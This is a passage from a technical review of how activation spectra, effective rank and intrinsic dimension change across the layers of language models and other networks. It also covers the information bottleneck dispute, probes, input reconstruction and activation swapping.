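If the nearest neighbour in layer A is always the nearest in layer B, Δ is 2/N, or almost 0. If A doesn't help predict neighbours in B, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is 1. The measure is asymmetric, because A may predict neighbours in B better than B predicts those in A.

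The imbalance from each layer to the first layer was highest around the peak in dimension, so texts that were close together at the peak were often far apart near the input. This is partly to be expected when using last tokens, because a token's vector mostly reflects the token itself near the input, and later layers mix in more of the preceding text.

Cheng and colleagues also counted how many of the following layers each layer could predict with Δ of at most 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, this threshold means that an input's nearest neighbour in the earlier layer has an average rank of 500 or better in the later one. The count dropped at the peak, where the dimension is highest, which suggests that the arrangement of inputs changes quickly there. Across models, however, the peak layers predicted one another's neighbours well, so separately trained networks arrange texts similarly at their peaks.

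### Why the measures disagree

Studies that find compression differ from those that find expansion in several ways at once. The table includes Delisle and Tan's analysis from the section on dominant directions because it shows the effect of changing only which tokens are included.

| Study | Rows of the matrix | Massive tokens | Mean removed | Geometry | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | tokens of one prompt | included | no | straight | compressed |
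| Eliasof | tokens of one prompt | included | yes | straight | compressed |
| Delisle and Tan | tokens of many texts | included | yes | straight | one direction dominates |
| Delisle and Tan, filtered | tokens of many texts | removed | yes | straight | no direction dominates |
| Cheng and colleagues | last tokens of many texts | mostly absent | makes no difference | curved | expanded |

The evidence is strongest for massive activations, because both the low prompt entropy and the dominant PC1 largely disappeared when earlier tests prevented or removed them. The analysis by Cheng and colleagues mostly avoids massive activations because it uses the last token of each 20-word sequence, which is usually an ordinary token.

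Centring seems to matter little for the tokens of a single prompt, since a valley appears with or without it, but it can have a large effect when each row is the average of a whole text. It does not change the intrinsic dimension, because subtracting the same vector from every point leaves all distances unchanged.

The choice of rows can produce opposite results even when nothing else differs. Suppose the first token of every 20-token prompt has a vector of length 1,000 and each of the others has a vector of length 10. Within each prompt, the first token accounts for 99.8 percent of the total squared length, so the entropy is close to zero, but the last tokens of 10,000 such prompts could still vary along hundreds of directions. Averaging may matter too. Cheng and colleagues link semantic processing to high dimension, while Valeriani and colleagues, who averaged over tokens, link it to low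 dimension. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their use of last tokens partly explains the difference, but they did not test this.

It is unclear how much the geometry contributes. In the earlier example of one eigenvalue of 90 and a hundred of 0.1, adding the large direction lowers the participation ratio from 100 to 1.2, but it would raise the intrinsic dimension from 100 to 101 because it adds one coordinate to the local description. So the two statistics can move in opposite directions on the same data, but the example doesn't show that they do so in the middle layers of a language model.

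One experiment could separate these explanations. It would record all tokens of the same 10,000 texts at every layer and track three measures across the layers: the effective rank over the tokens of each text, excluding the massive ones; the effective rank over the last tokens of the texts; and the intrinsic dimension over those last tokens. If both last-token measures peak in the middle layers, the choice of rows explains the disagreement better than the geometry does. If only the intrinsic dimension peaks there, the geometry matters.

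### A molecular model that broadens with depth

Not every network has a valley or peak in its middle layers. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* analyses Frad, an encoder with nine layers and 256 coordinates, trained to remove noise from atom positions. The study pooled each layer's activations over atoms to get one vector for each of 30,000 small molecules.

| Layer | PC1 | Top five | Reported effective rank |
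|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 83.3% | 3.1 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 71.4% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 35.0% | 71.5% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 28.5% | 62.0% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 23.2% | 56.7% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 23.1% | 54.6% | 4.8 |
| 6 | 25.7% | 61.2% | 4.4 |
| 7 | 16.3% | 49.9% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 13.6% | 45.0% | 6.2 |

The variance spreads over more directions with depth, apart from small reversals at layers 2 and 6. The variance shares are more reliable than the effective ranks, which don't match the paper's formula, the exponential of the entropy. Given the printed shares, that formula must give at least about 6 at layer 0 and 15 at layer 8. The trend is the same either way, but the paper's effective ranks shouldn't be compared with those from other studies.

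The profile also depends on the pooling. It shows how whole molecules differ from one another, but not whether the atoms within a molecule become more alike, so it resembles dataset entropy more than prompt entropy.

### How the MLP spreads variance

Inside a transformer block, the MLP maps a token's vector to a wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and maps the result back. The nonlinear function can turn one direction of variation into several.

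Suppose the first step produces the activations (t, −t), with t spread evenly between −1 and 1. All points lie on a line, so the participation ratio is 1. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Positive values of t then give (t, 0) and negative values give (0, −t), so the line bends at a right angle. The two principal components account for 80 and 20 percent of the variance, and the participation ratio rises to 1.47. PC1 still follows t, while PC2 follows the absolute value of t, so the added direction carries no new information about the input.

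In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) measured this effect while training GPT-2 models and small models similar to Llama. They computed the covariance over all tokens in a batch just before and just after the nonlinear function. In a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights, the participation ratio and entropy were higher after the function, and the leading eigenvalues were less dominant. The increase happened with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother alternative. ReLU reached a stable level sooner, while GELU ended with a higher participation ratio.

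Normalisation affects how much the MLPs spread the variance across directions. When Jha and Reagen removed it from the whole model, the first six MLPs of the GELU version left nearly all the variance in a few directions. In the ReLU version, the first two MLPs compensated by raising the participation ratio by a factor of roughly 20 to 300. Perplexity rose from 2.71 to 3.22 with GELU but only from 2.77 to 2.99 with ReLU. The models that spread the variance more also predicted better, but they used a different nonlinear function too, so the spreading may not be the cause.

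The position of the normalisation also affects the spectrum. Most current language models normalise the input to each step, while the original transformer normalised the residual stream after each addition. When Jha and Reagen widened the MLP from one to eight times the width of the stream, the participation ratio grew almost in proportion to the MLP's width in models that normalise before each step. It grew more slowly in models that normalise after each addition, so a wider MLP used a smaller fraction of its coordinates.

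The training algorithm also changes the profile. In a GPT-2 model with 350 million weights, AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, left the early MLPs with few active directions before the nonlinear function, which then spread the variance out again. Muon, a newer algorithm, kept the variance spread out from the start and gave the middle MLPs the highest participation ratio. Two models' profiles may therefore differ because of how the models were trained rather than what they learned.

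These results don't contradict the compression valley. They describe the wide space inside the MLP, while the valley appears mainly in the residual stream.

### What accumulates in the residual stream

Each block adds its output to the stream, so the spectrum at one layer constrains the next. If S is the covariance of the stream, U that of the new output and C the covariance between the two, the updated stream has covariance

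S′ = S + U + C + Cᵀ

When the output is uncorrelated with the stream, the last two terms vanish and every direction keeps the variance it had. If PC1 holds 90 of 100 units of variance and each block adds 10 units in other directions, PC1's share falls to 50 percent after eight blocks, even though no block removes variance from it. A block can lower the share faster by writing the opposite of what the stream already contains, which makes C negative. Late layers do this when they cancel massive activations.

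*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured the build-up in Llama 3.1 8B by recording the last token's vector before every attention and MLP step for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Most coordinates grew in magnitude with depth and kept their sign. Across passages, the correlation between a coordinate's values at one recording point and the next was typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth. The changes in the vectors also grew larger, most steeply in the last third of the network. Because of these correlations, neighbouring points in a depth profile are far from independent.

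What the components represent can also change while the profile stays flat. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* compares the component scores of neighbouring layers in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, using the centred activations of the last token. In this comparison, the PC1 scores hardly changed from layer to layer, but the agreement between neighbouring layers' top three components fell sharply at layers 4 and 12. This pattern disappeared when the comparison included the top ten components. Plotting the agreement between neighbouring layers next to the eigenvalue statistics would show such changes.

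### Changes during pretraining

Depth profiles develop during pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The direction of change depends on the measurement, as it does in finished models.

| Study | Measurement | Change during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | entropy over the tokens of a prompt | falls steadily in the middle layers |
| Eliasof | effective rank over the tokens of a prompt | a valley forms in a flat profile |
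| Cheng and colleagues | intrinsic dimension over last tokens | rises at every layer |
| Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* | effective rank over last tokens | falls, rises, then falls again |
| Jha and Reagen | participation ratio inside the MLP | rises |

Li and colleagues analysed saved copies of OLMo-2 and Pythia models from different points in training. During the first steps, while the learning rate was still increasing, the effective rank of the last layer collapsed and the models produced repetitive text. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The prediction error fell almost steadily throughout, so it did not reveal these phases. Intermediate layers went through the same phases, and the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2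 model showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

Li and colleagues show in simplified models that such phases can arise when some tokens are much more common than others and the activations have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. The same mechanism may operate in full-sized models, but this result does not prove that it does.

Li and Cheng both used last tokens and Pythia models, so their results are the closest available comparison of linear and nonlinear measures. The effective rank, a linear measure, falls in the late phase of training, while the intrinsic dimension, a nonlinear one, reaches its highest values at the end of training. Both would happen if the leading directions gained variance while the smaller ones continued to separate neighbouring texts. This is a conjecture, because the two studies used different texts.

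Skean and colleagues found that the early layers of Pythia-410M changed little after the first part of training, while the middle layers kept changing. A profile from a partly trained model may therefore be close to final in the early layers but not in the middle ones.

### Changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns from example answers, and in direct preference optimisation it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Li and colleagues report that both increase the effective rank. Reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, reduces it, and this reduction coincides with less varied output.

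Other comparisons give less uniform results. Skean and colleagues found higher prompt entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math than in the general Qwen 2.5. They attribute this to fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning, but Qwen 2.5-Math was also pretrained further on mathematics. They also compared Llama3-8B with two versions converted to read text in both directions. Prompt entropy was higher than in the original for the version with only unsupervised training, but lower for the one with an added supervised stage, so the direction of reading doesn't determine the change by itself. According to Eliasof, models trained to follow instructions still have the valley.

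These changes can occur without a comparable change in the spectrum of the weights. *GRRR* (2026) compares weight matrices before and after 29 stages of further training and finds their singular values almost unchanged. The training mainly changes the directions on which the matrices act.

Training can change the spectrum of a layer's activations by rotating its weight matrix, even if the matrix's singular values stay the same. Suppose a layer's inputs have variances of 1 and 9 along two perpendicular axes, and its weight matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, so it stretches one axis by a factor of 3 and leaves the other unchanged. If it stretches the axis with less variance, the outputs have variances of 9 and 9 and a participation ratio of 2. If training rotates the matrix so that it stretches the other axis, the variances become 1 and 81, and the participation ratio falls to 1.02.

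## What a narrow spectrum says about information

A layer can "compress" its input in three senses: its activations can vary along fewer directions, hold fewer bits of information about the input, or lose information needed for a task. PCA measures only how variance is spread over directions, and variance can concentrate in fewer directions without either of the other two happening.

### Three meanings of "compress"

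The information that activations T hold about an input X is their mutual information,

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X) is the entropy of the input, which measures how uncertain we are about it. H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once we know T. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates.

Suppose the input consists of two independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, so its participation ratio is 2. If a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1,000, the variances become 1,000,000 and 1, and the participation ratio falls to 1.000002. The layer has lost no information, because dividing the first coordinate by 1,000 restores the input exactly.

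An exact real number can hold infinitely many bits, so measuring information in bits requires some noise. If noise with variance 0.01 is added to each coordinate after the scaling, a coordinate with variance λ holds ½ log₂(1 + λ/0.01) bits. This gives 3.3 bits for a variance of 1 and 13.3 bits for a variance of 1,000,000. The scaling therefore raises the two coordinates' total information about the input from 6.7 to 16.6 bits, even though it narrows the spectrum.

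Now add a task, deciding whether the second coordinate is positive.

| Layer keeps | Participation ratio before noise | Bits about the input | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| both coordinates, unscaled | 2 | 6.7 | 97% |
| both, with the first multiplied by 1,000 | 1.000002 | 16.6 | 97% |
| only the first, multiplied by 1,000 | 1 | 13.3 | 50% |
| only the second | 1 | 3.3 | 97% |

In the scaled layer, the second coordinate accounts for only one millionth of the variance and a fifth of the bits, but it contains all the information the task needs. Dropping the first coordinate therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, even though it removes almost all the variance and four fifths of the bits.

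### Why a wider spectrum is no gain in information

Let T₂ be a layer that depends on the input only through an earlier layer T₁. The data processing inequality states that

I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁)

To prove it, expand the information in both layers together in two ways:

I(X;T₁) + I(X;T₂|T₁) = I(X;T₂) + I(X;T₁|T₂)

The second term on the left is zero, because T₂ adds nothing about X once we know T₁. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X;T₁) is at least as large as I(X;T₂). *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) applies this to every layer, which shows that the information about X can't increase with depth.

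The late rise in effective rank after the compression valley therefore can't restore details that the middle layers lost, though it may make the remaining information easier for the next step to use. The scaling example is consistent with the rule even though its information rises, because the layer scales the clean coordinates and the noise is added afterward.

In a transformer, the residual stream z goes into the MLP and also around it through a skip connection, so the next state is MLP(z) + z. That state can hold more information than MLP(z) alone. When applying the inequality, the earlier layer is therefore z and the later layer is MLP(z) + z.

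The inequality applies to the vectors of all tokens together, but a single token's vector can gain information about the text because attention moves information between tokens. So some of the increase in dimension that Cheng and colleagues measured over last tokens may reflect a real gain in information for those tokens, though not for the layer as a whole. Averages over tokens can also gain information, since the average at one layer doesn't determine the average at the next.

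Estimates can violate the inequality even where it must hold. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of the image network VGG16 in which the estimates violated the inequality at only one layer. VGG16 has no skip connections, so that violation points to an error in the estimate.

### When the spectrum does limit information

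The formula for one noisy coordinate extends to a whole layer. If the activations are normally distributed and every direction receives independent noise of variance γ, then

I(X;T) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + λₖ/γ)

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the covariance before the noise. For activations with any other distribution the right-hand side is an upper limit, because the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given covariance.

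If the total variance and the noise are fixed, concentrating the variance reduces information. With the eigenvalues 20 and 5 from the mass and speed example and a noise variance of 1, the layer holds 3.5 bits. Splitting the same total variance evenly, into 12.5 and 12.5, gives 3.8 bits, and splitting it into 24.9 and 0.1 gives 2.4 bits. The scaling example is different because it increases the total variance.

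A related formula replaces noise with an error tolerance. If a description of the activations may have a mean squared error of up to D along each direction, the number of bits it needs is

R = Σ max(0, ½ log₂(λₖ/D))

Directions with no more variance than the error tolerance D need no bits. For eigenvalues of 20 and 5, a tolerance of 1 requires 3.3 bits, and a tolerance of 5 requires exactly 1 bit, all of it for PC1. The number of bits therefore depends on how much error the later layers can tolerate, which PCA doesn't measure.

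Even under these assumptions, variance and mutual information can rank layers differently. Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the inputs to four layers of ResNet18 as normally distributed, with covariances taken from the real network, and compared trained filters with random ones of equal output power. In three of the layers, the trained filters held less information at every noise level. In one layer at the lowest noise, they held 206 bits, compared with 261 for the random filters. But in two of those three layers, a linear decoder recovered more of the input's variance from the trained filters when the noise was low. Recovered variance depends mostly on the strongest directions of the input, while mutual information also depends on the weaker ones.

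### The information bottleneck dispute

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that training itself compresses information. Their networks had up to seven small hidden layers and learned a yes-or-no rule for classifying 4,096 input patterns. The hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. To estimate information, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical.

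The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of examples. They believed this compression largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting.

Saxe and colleagues challenged these claims in 2018. They found no compression phase in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), they also showed that networks can generalise without one, and that a similar pattern appears when every update uses the full dataset. These updates have no sampling noise, so sampling noise can't be the general cause of the pattern.

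Binning helps explain why the type of unit matters. As the weights of a tanh network grow, many outputs approach −1 or 1 and fall into the outermost bins, where different outputs count as the same value in the estimate. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs need not pile up this way.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) identified a more basic problem in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. A network without randomness always gives the same activations T for the same input X, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). If 4,096 equally likely inputs all produce different activations, however slight the differences, H(T) is 12 bits. With tanh units this is true for practically any weights, so I(X;T) stays at 12 bits throughout training (for continuous inputs, it is infinite). When Goldfeld and colleagues used smaller bins, their estimates approached the constant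 value, so the changes that earlier studies plotted were an effect of the binning.

They added normally distributed noise to every hidden unit so that the information about the input would be finite and could change. Small amounts of noise hardly affected performance. A digit classifier averaged 50 errors without noise and 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. In some of these networks, information about the input fell during training, and it always changed in line with how tightly the inputs clustered.

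A noisy unit with four equally likely inputs, three of them from one class, shows how clustering can reduce information. If the noise is too small to blur the four outputs together, the unit holds 2 bits. If training moves the three outputs from the same class so close together that the noise hides their differences, the unit holds only 0.81 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in networks without noise, and concluded that the binned estimates had been measuring clustering.

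Later replies kept part of the original claim. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) reported compression using methods that adapt to the activations, but they still needed binning or added noise to get a finite value for the information. In his thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv (2022) accepts that clustering causes the compression and notes that it can occur earlier or later in training, depending on the initial weights.

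Mutual information is also finite, without any added noise, in networks whose activations have finitely many possible values. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) calculated it exactly for such networks in *Information Bottleneck*. The output layer showed both phases, but with tanh units the last hidden layer was the only hidden layer that compressed information, and larger networks lost none. The calculation is exact only for the examples in the dataset. A layer of eight units with 8-bit values has about 10¹⁹ possible states. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) calculate in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* that a reliable estimate for all possible inputs would take about 10³⁵ examples.

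With too few examples, every input has its own pattern of activations, and the estimate of a layer's information about the input is log₂ N bits for N examples, whatever the true value. To limit the number of possible patterns, Nothnagel and Geiger used units that output only 0 or 1 and mostly measured layers of at most ten units. Across 375 networks, information about the input usually ended training at least 25 percent below its peak. In one digit classifier that was 96.8 percent accurate, a layer ended with slightly more than 3.3 bits, about enough to identify one of ten classes.

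However, less information did not consistently go with better accuracy. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the architecture, layer and dataset. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information either by dropping irrelevant details or by becoming useless for the task. Compression during training is common in small networks with discrete units, but it isn't a general explanation of why networks generalise.

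### Do language models merge different prompts?

A language model has a finite number of possible prompts up to a given length. If each prompt produces a different state, a layer's information about the prompt is constant, as in the tanh networks. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost certainly produce different states in transformers that generate text from left to right. The proof assumes smooth nonlinear functions, random initial weights and ordinary gradient descent.

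Nikolaou and colleagues consider the squared distance between the last-token states of two prompts as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of landing in the zero-volume set, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

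They also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no two identical states at any layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Some of this increase occurs because residual stream vectors grow with depth. Even in the middle layers, where prompt entropy is lowest, different prompts had different states.

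Different states can still be too close to tell apart in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions, but reports that the smallest distance between states can shrink substantially with longer texts or aggressive rounding of the numbers. A later layer may not respond to such small differences, so a layer can keep all the information in principle while the network uses only part of it.

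### Why middle layers do well on some tasks

Skean and colleagues tested the activations of every layer on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use a text's vector to classify, cluster or rank texts. In nearly every task, a middle layer beat the last one by 2 to 16 percent. Choosing the best of many layers by their scores on these same tasks exaggerates the gain somewhat, but the best layers were consistently near the middle.

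Skean and colleagues explain this as balanced compression. They argue that the middle layers keep enough information while discarding low-level noise, and that the last layer is too specialised in the training objective. They treat the drop in matrix-based entropy as a sign that noise is being filtered out.

The other explanation is that massive activations lower the entropy without discarding content. If so, the middle layers may do well for another reason, for example because they have combined words with their context but not yet turned the result into a prediction of the next token.

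Several results favour this second account of the entropy. Preventing the massive activations removed the valley, as described earlier. Middle layers also had an advantage in BERT, whose entropy stays high throughout, so the advantage doesn't require low entropy. Image models give some support to the first account. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which has a valley, but rose until the end in four models without a comparable valley. However, AIM also has a different training objective from the other four, which could cause both the valley and the peak.

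Matrix-based entropy is also a poor substitute for mutual information. Skean and colleagues give a theorem in which entropy is an upper limit on the information about the input, and they interpret this entropy as matrix-based entropy. That interpretation fails when four equally likely inputs have the one-dimensional activations 1, 2, 3 and 4. The activations identify the input and so carry 2 bits of information about it, but their matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which makes the matrix-based entropy zero.

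Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues combine the two accounts. They argue that massive activations cause the low entropy and that the middle layers also discard redundant detail, which helps with embedding tasks. In their own tests of larger models on the same 32 tasks, layers between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the network performed 10 to 20 percent better than early and late layers.

Predicting text gave a different profile. With the model's output step applied directly to intermediate layers, perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. By the data processing inequality, the late layers can't contain more information about the text than the middle ones. They convert the information already there into a form the output step can use.

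Repeating the 32 tasks with the massive activations prevented would help distinguish the two accounts. If the middle layers kept their advantage while their entropy stayed high, low entropy would not explain that advantage. A loss of accuracy would be harder to interpret, because preventing massive activations can also remove attention sinks.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property of the input, such as an object's mass, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the layer holds information about that property. Its prediction error even gives a lower limit on the amount:

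I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − L

where Y is the property and L the probe's average held-out cross-entropy, measured in bits. For two equally likely classes H(Y) is 1 bit, so a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits shows that the layer holds at least 0.8 bits about the class.

A probe's failure is less informative than its success, because a stronger probe might succeed. Researchers disagree about how strong a probe should be, since a simple one can miss information that is present and a complex one may do much of the task itself. Running the same probe on an untrained network helps show how much of its accuracy comes from the network's training, and running it on shuffled labels helps show how much comes from chance.

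Alain and Bengio found that linear probes predict the class of an image more accurately from deeper layers of convolutional networks. Those layers can't gain information about the image, so accuracy must rise because the class becomes easier to read with a linear probe.

### Reconstructing the input

Researchers can also train a decoder to recover the whole input instead of one property. For each layer of nine image networks, Spiridonov and colleagues trained a separate linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's own input from its output. They measured success by R², the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovers on held-out patches.

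In seven of the networks, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. Much of this loss comes from the networks' design, because a layer with few outputs can't preserve an input that varies in many directions. Of 13 trained models, including four trained on smaller images, 10 had layers that preserved less of the input than random layers did, but the average difference was never larger than about 0.1.

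Spiridonov and colleagues used PCA to count the components needed for 98 percent of the input's variance, then divided that count by the layer's number of output channels. This ratio predicted R² better than the layer's nominal dimensions did. Four ResNet50 layers of identical shape had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and respective R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. A spectrum can thus help to predict loss when we compare it with the capacity of the next step.

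For text, Nikolaou and colleagues use an algorithm that recovers one token at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the recorded state, then keeping that token and moving on to the next. It recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from the states of GPT-2 Small. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered 97.5 percent of 10-token prompts exactly. A smaller search recovered 66.9 percent, so most of its failures came from the search and not from missing information.

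These methods use the state at every position, so each step has only one unknown token. Recovering a whole text from a single vector is much harder. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct texts of up to 512 tokens from the last token's final state. For a transformer trained to predict the next token, the decoder got 5.0 percent of tokens right, compared with 4.7 percent for an untrained transformer. For a transformer trained to reproduce its input, a new decoder got 33.5 percent right.

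Badger's result doesn't contradict the proof that different prompts have different states. A unique state identifies its prompt in principle, but a decoder of limited size may be unable to recover the prompt. Reports of reconstruction accuracy therefore need to include the length of the text, the number of vectors available and the decoding effort.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Probes and decoders show what a layer contains, and swapping shows what the rest of the network uses. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, A and B, that differ in one parameter, such as a heavy and a light object moving at the same speed. Part of A's activation then gets replaced with the matching part of B's:

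x′ = x_A + V Vᵀ(x_B − x_A)

where the columns of V are the components under test. If the network now gives the answer for B, these components are enough to change its answer about mass. Swapping only the remaining directions tests whether low-variance components can do the same. As a control, swapping between two objects of equal mass should leave the answer about mass unchanged.

Replacing A's activations with those of B across the entire layer tests whether a difference between A and B still affects the output. If no output changes, the network no longer uses that difference after this layer, although a probe might still detect it. In a transformer, the swap must cover every token position, because later attention steps could otherwise recover A's mass from tokens that still have their original activations.

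Bell used a related intervention, replacing the last token's state in a middle layer with a projection of it. Removing the 128 directions with the largest gradients changed Mistral-7B's next-token probabilities by only 0.06 nats of KL divergence, while keeping only those directions changed them by several nats. The difference is partly because the first projection discards about 3 percent of the dimensions and the second discards about 97 percent.
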